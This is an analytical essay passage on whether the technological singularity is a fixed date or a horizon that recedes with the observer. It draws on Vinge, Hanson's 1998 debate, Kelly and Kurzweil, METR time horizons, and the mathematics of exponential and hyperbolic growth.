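Ord writes that an infinite METR horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length. That follows from the fitted formula if β stays fixed, because the success rate on every task approaches 100% as h grows without limit. But the definition of the horizon requires only that the success rate never fall below the chosen level as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon.

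Nobody could measure an infinite time horizon directly. A system that solved every task in METR's set would show only that its horizon was longer than the set could measure. Task lengths are also based on how long people take, which is already difficult to measure for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

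An infinite time horizon on software tasks would still be a remarkable achievement. METR excludes tasks that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A system with an infinite horizon could work on a single project for as long as a human expert could, including through years of debugging in which each fix reveals another bug.

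An infinite time horizon would not make a system arbitrarily capable, as Kwa and colleagues point out. Another system might still solve much harder problems or use far less computing power. The result also may not carry over to other work. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

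Ord adds that a system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually from experience. The time horizon also measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work, so an infinite value wouldn't imply a shorter generation time. A system that could complete a project of any length might still need months to train its successor.

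## Unpredictability as a horizon that moves with the observer

Vinge used the word "singularity" for a limit to prediction. Forecasts can fail without any quantity becoming infinite, so a finite supply of people and computers does not count against this version. Some critics object that the limit has no date and recedes as observers approach it, like the horizon ahead of a ship.

### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's event horizon

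According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. These minds would speed up progress and create still greater minds in even less time. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century, and the old rules would no longer apply.

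Vinge saw signs of this limit in science fiction. Writers who extrapolated technology carefully had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even stories about civilisations spread over several planets seemed to lie beyond it. When Vinge began writing, a radical idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it took about 18 months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

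Vinge thought the future would become unpredictable in this way only if superhuman minds appeared. Without them, he expected fast growth to produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. A limit on computing power could therefore prevent his singularity only if it were too low for anyone to build such minds. He took that possibility seriously, because some researchers thought the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the day. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

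In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) likewise rejected the idea of a point of infinity. He compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside. Outsiders can still reason about what is inside, and Kurzweil thinks people can similarly make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. A writer on Science 2.0 calls such a threshold a "horizon singularity", as opposed to an infinite one.

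The metaphor does suggest a definite threshold, though. A black hole's event horizon is in a definite place and a ship can cross it, whereas the horizon at sea moves with the ship.

### How much anyone could still predict

Hanson compiled *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) to have Vinge's idea properly examined. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the argument then continued for two weeks on Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists.

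Many of the commentators attacked the claim that the future would be unknowable. Hanson thought our view of it fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and know a good deal about minds in general. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands.

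The programmer Hal Finney answered such analogies differently. He argued that insects don't understand people at all but can still predict what matters to them. Butterflies sensibly avoid large animals, including humans, and lice have long thrived on human bodies. People might likewise predict a few important things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything those minds think about.

Bostrom thought people could predict quite a lot. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, economics would help to predict their behaviour. The values of the people who created these minds might also determine what the world eventually looked like. Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no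 reason to steer towards a good one, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to.

The prediction from values is the weakest of these. It works only if the creators pass their values on, and Bostrom conceded that they could make a serious mistake. Even if they succeeded, knowing what a superintelligence wants would not show which arrangement of matter best provides it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a forecast is useful if people can use it to tell which futures are more probable than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future is therefore unpredictable in Vinge's sense only if people can't judge any outcome to be more probable than another.

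Nielsen then pointed out that physics and mathematics can rule out some futures. Signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light, whoever sends them. In 1982 physicists used only principles familiar since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer. Nielsen was less confident about how political and economic institutions would develop, which is probably what most people would want to know.

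Vinge had once suggested that, after the singularity, humans might be able to attain any goal they could state and measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, though he found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with the unconscious part supplying extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge still found the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past very credible. He also defended speculating about life after the singularity, partly for fun and partly because it would be a matter of life and death if the transition were slow.

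Hanson accepted the milder wording in a follow-up message, *Singularity* (1998), and said the real disagreement was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he thought was only decades away. Hanson was not persuaded that faster processors mean faster progress. He argued that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and that computers had become much faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much.

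That exchange left little of the opaque wall idea except the possibility that a great deal of change would happen in a short time, and that possibility depends on the growth curve.

### A separate horizon for each observer

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, thought the future would become unpredictable at different points for different people, rather than all at once. Any prediction, he wrote, involves an observer who estimates particular quantities for a certain time ahead. How far ahead people can predict depends on what they follow and how well they understand it. He thought this singularity had already arrived for most people. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer and implies many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position".

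Michael Lorrey made the point more strongly on the mailing list. As people use technology to become more intelligent, they can also imagine more, so the horizon should retreat as they approach it. They would always consider themselves human and think the superhuman was still to come. Lorrey concluded that nobody will ever reach the singularity.

Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might see the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Calling a child an enhanced four-cell embryo leaves out nearly everything of interest, even though the child in some sense grew continuously from one. So the horizon might retreat only for people who change with the technology, and it could be quite close for everyone else.

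Szabo thought the idea was too weak to be worth a special name. If a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, he argued, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader replied that both are partly predictable. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and statisticians can describe their occasional violent swings. Climate scientists disagree by only a few degrees about future warming. These forecasts are much better than treating every outcome as equally likely, which the reader thought was the best anyone could do for the world after Vinge's singularity.

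The reply is right about markets and weather, but Nielsen's examples suggest that it makes the world after the singularity too mysterious. Szabo's comparison also misses that Vinge's horizon was supposed to get closer, while the horizon for weather forecasts stays about the same distance away. Forecasters can predict day-to-day weather for perhaps two weeks, and tomorrow they will still be able to predict about two weeks ahead.

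### Why exponential growth always seems to be taking off

Kevin Kelly made the best-known case for a moving horizon in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, to which Kurzweil replied in 2006. Kelly argued that people who look back along an exponential curve always see it turn sharply upwards just where they are standing, so the singularity is "a traveling mirage" that moves with them.

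The mathematics supports him. Moving a time s along an exponential only multiplies it by a constant:

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

If the chart's vertical scale shrinks by the same constant, the new curve lies exactly on top of the old one. Suppose something doubles every two years. On a chart drawn today, its level ten years ago is only 3% of the current height, and half of the climb has happened in the last two years. On a chart drawn ten years from now, today's level will be at 3%, and half of the climb will again have happened in the last two years. Plots by Philip Winston in Kelly's essay show this pattern decade after decade.

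Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the same effect in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon", but expected living through the singularity to feel manageable, because the exponential "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but denied that this makes every point equally important. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then 40 million followed a curve of the same shape but changed how people lived.

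An exponential curve has no special point of its own, but the technology it tracks may reach a threshold, such as the level at which machines can do all the work of AI researchers. Water that warms by one degree a minute will boil at 100 degrees, even though nothing in a chart of its temperature up to 99 degrees marks the boiling point. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales linked the singularity to changes of this kind in *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011). A reader raised this objection when Kelly republished his essay in 2026. Kelly conceded that he had confused a change in the rules with an explosion in the rate of progress, and agreed that a change in the rules could come "any day now".

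### How the horizon moves on a hyperbola

Kelly's argument doesn't work for a hyperbola. An observer moving along a hyperbola gets closer to t*, which is the same date for everyone. When p = 2, the time left is the reciprocal of the current growth rate, so the observer can calculate it. Growth of 10% a year means that 10 years remain, and growth of 50% a year means that two remain.

A simple illustration combines this fixed date with a moving prediction horizon. Suppose that observers can see a fixed number of doublings ahead, k. This is only an assumption, as nobody has measured foresight in doublings, but it captures the idea that forecasts fail after a certain amount of change and not after a certain number of years. If R years remain on a hyperbola with p = 2, the next k doublings take R/2 + R/4 + …, with k terms. The observer can therefore see

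R(1 − 2^(−k)) years ahead.

The table takes k as 3 and puts t* at year 16. For comparison, it includes an exponential that doubles every two years.

| Year now | Years left until t* | Hyperbola: years of foresight | Hyperbola: horizon falls in year | Exponential: years of foresight | Exponential: horizon falls in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
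| 12 | 4 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 14 | 2 | 1.75 | 15.75 | 6 | 20 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.875 | 15.875 | 6 | 21 |

Under exponential growth, the horizon is always six years away, so it moves forward a year every year. Under hyperbolic growth, it moves forward only an eighth of a year each year and never goes beyond t*. Chislenko is right that no observer reaches it before t*, but the observer's foresight shrinks from 14 years to less than one.

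The horizon can move with the observer and still have a fixed limit. Vinge suggested something like this in 1993 when he wrote that the singularity "moves closer as we accelerate".

Better foresight helps much less when growth is hyperbolic than when it is exponential. Four years before t*, an observer who can see six doublings ahead instead of three sees only about five months further on the hyperbola, but 12 years ahead instead of 6 on the exponential. Lorrey's argument that smarter people will see further therefore fails if growth is hyperbolic. No finite improvement in foresight, measured in doublings, lets an observer see past t*.

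How far ahead the observer can see also depends on the growth exponent p. For any p above 1, the distance is R(1 − 2^(−k(p−1))) years. When p is 1.1 and k is 3, this is only 19% of the time left, or three years when 16 remain. The horizon then moves forward by about 0.8 years for every year that passes, so for a long time an observer could easily mistake it for the horizon under exponential growth.

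A ceiling keeps foresight from shrinking to nothing. In the earlier example of a hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity passes 125 about 11 days before the original blow-up date. Less than three doublings remain after that, so an observer who can see three doublings ahead can see all the growth that is left. Foresight shrinks to about six weeks and then, at least for this quantity, extends forever. The period of unpredictability would be brief, though knowing how much computing power exists doesn't show what anyone will do with it.

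Vinge's remark about the spread of ideas shows how unreliable such arithmetic is. On a hyperbola, foresight shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity. Suppose that the time an idea takes to spread is a fair measure of foresight, that Vinge's "decades" means 20 years, and that he began writing in about 1965. A fall to 18 months by 1993 would then put the singularity in about 1995.

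### Does the date stay put?

A more reliable test is to estimate the blow-up date repeatedly as new data arrive. If growth is hyperbolic, the estimates should settle around one date. If there is no blow-up, they must eventually move later, because each estimate falls after the time it is made.

For a hyperbola with p = 2, the estimated time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. If growth is exponential at 10% a year, a forecaster who fits this hyperbola will always conclude that infinity is 10 years away, so the predicted date slips by one year every year. If the growth rate is falling, the date slips faster.

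World population fails the test badly. Growth of 2.1% in 1970 would have put the blow-up about 48 years ahead, in 2018. Growth of 0.83% in 2026 puts it about 120 years ahead, in 2146, so the projected date moved 128 years later over 56 years.

Growth can accelerate without reaching a singularity. On Ord's curve, where growth rises steadily from month to month, the same fit gives a blow-up in month 7.7 when made after six months, and in month 12.8 when made after twelve. Each estimate looks alarmingly close at the time, but the second date is five months later than the first.

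The same check works for the *AI 2027* assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Under this assumption, the time left until the horizon becomes infinite is always ten times the current doubling time. The original blow-up date was July 2028. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, moves it to November 2029, a slip of 16 months over a period of 20 months. This isn't conclusive, because the estimated doubling time is an average over several models.

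Forecasters' own dates are weaker evidence, since people can keep or change a date for many reasons. In the 1960s, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for 30 years, so he gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil's 2005 book put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merging of people with computers at around 2045. But Kurzweil's dates mark when exponential curves reach particular levels, and a steady exponential reaches any given level on a fixed date, so even if the dates prove right, they won't be evidence of a vertical asymptote.

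The test also helps with one of Kurzweil's most disputed charts. The chart plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one, with both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stops some years before the present. When Kevin Drum extended it in the *Washington Monthly* in 2005, it seemed to show that the singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away.

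Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend the chart. Its time axis is logarithmic, so equal steps go from 100 years ago to 10 years ago to one year ago and never reach the present. He is right, but this also means the chart can't support a future date for the singularity. Kelly thought that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same line in 1800 (though he died in 1790) and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

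Whether that is true depends on where the pattern comes from. Suppose the gaps between great events really do halve each time and reach zero in 2045. The events would fall in 445, 1245, 1645, 1845, 1945, 1995 and so on. Someone in 1845 would know of gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years, and could calculate that the remaining gaps add up to 200 years. Someone in 1995 would also know of the gaps of 100 and 50 years, and could calculate that 50 years were left, so both would arrive at 2045.

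But the pattern could also come from the people who make the lists. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that it appears automatically if they lock their timelines to the present day. Someone who picks events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago gets gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years, which shrink toward zero as the dates approach the present. List-makers in any century would therefore find a blow-up date in their own present. Comparing lists compiled in different centuries would help to separate the two explanations.

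### Choosing whatever is about to peak

Forecasters can also keep predicting a blow-up after an earlier prediction fails by changing what they measure. Chislenko noticed this in 1998. People first worried about population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space. By the 1990s they were plotting computer memory and speed. At each stage, Chislenko wrote, people pay most attention to the quantities that are "just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends. All of history then looks like preparation for that one quantity to explode, and people forget that they recently felt the same about another.

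He didn't think much of projecting trends without studying what causes them. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

The choice creates a bias, because someone who searches many quantities for the one that has recently accelerated most will tend to pick one in the steepest part of an S-curve, before the slowdown. Each hyperbola may fit well at first and then fail, while the general belief that some quantity is heading for infinity is never tested. The slipping-date test is therefore fair only if the forecaster names the quantity in advance and keeps to it.

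Vinge accepted Chislenko's observation but thought that computing power was different. Powerful computers could plausibly produce superhuman minds, whereas nobody had a good reason to think that more people or more energy would do so on their own. Hardware is therefore important whether or not it is the fashionable trend.

So far people have stayed interested in computing, though Chislenko expected them to lose interest soon. The clock speed of ordinary processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, but total AI computing capacity is still growing more than threefold a year, 28 years after he wrote. Vinge's reason for focusing on computing power has also held up well, since AI now does a growing share of AI research. But in his reply he defends it as the right quantity to watch without giving a reason to expect it to follow a hyperbola. AI forecasters have also begun to switch measures again,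 from computing power to time horizons and now to research judgement and the share of research that AI automates. The newer measures are closer to what matters, but after each switch forecasters have to build a new record before they can tell whether the predicted date is slipping.
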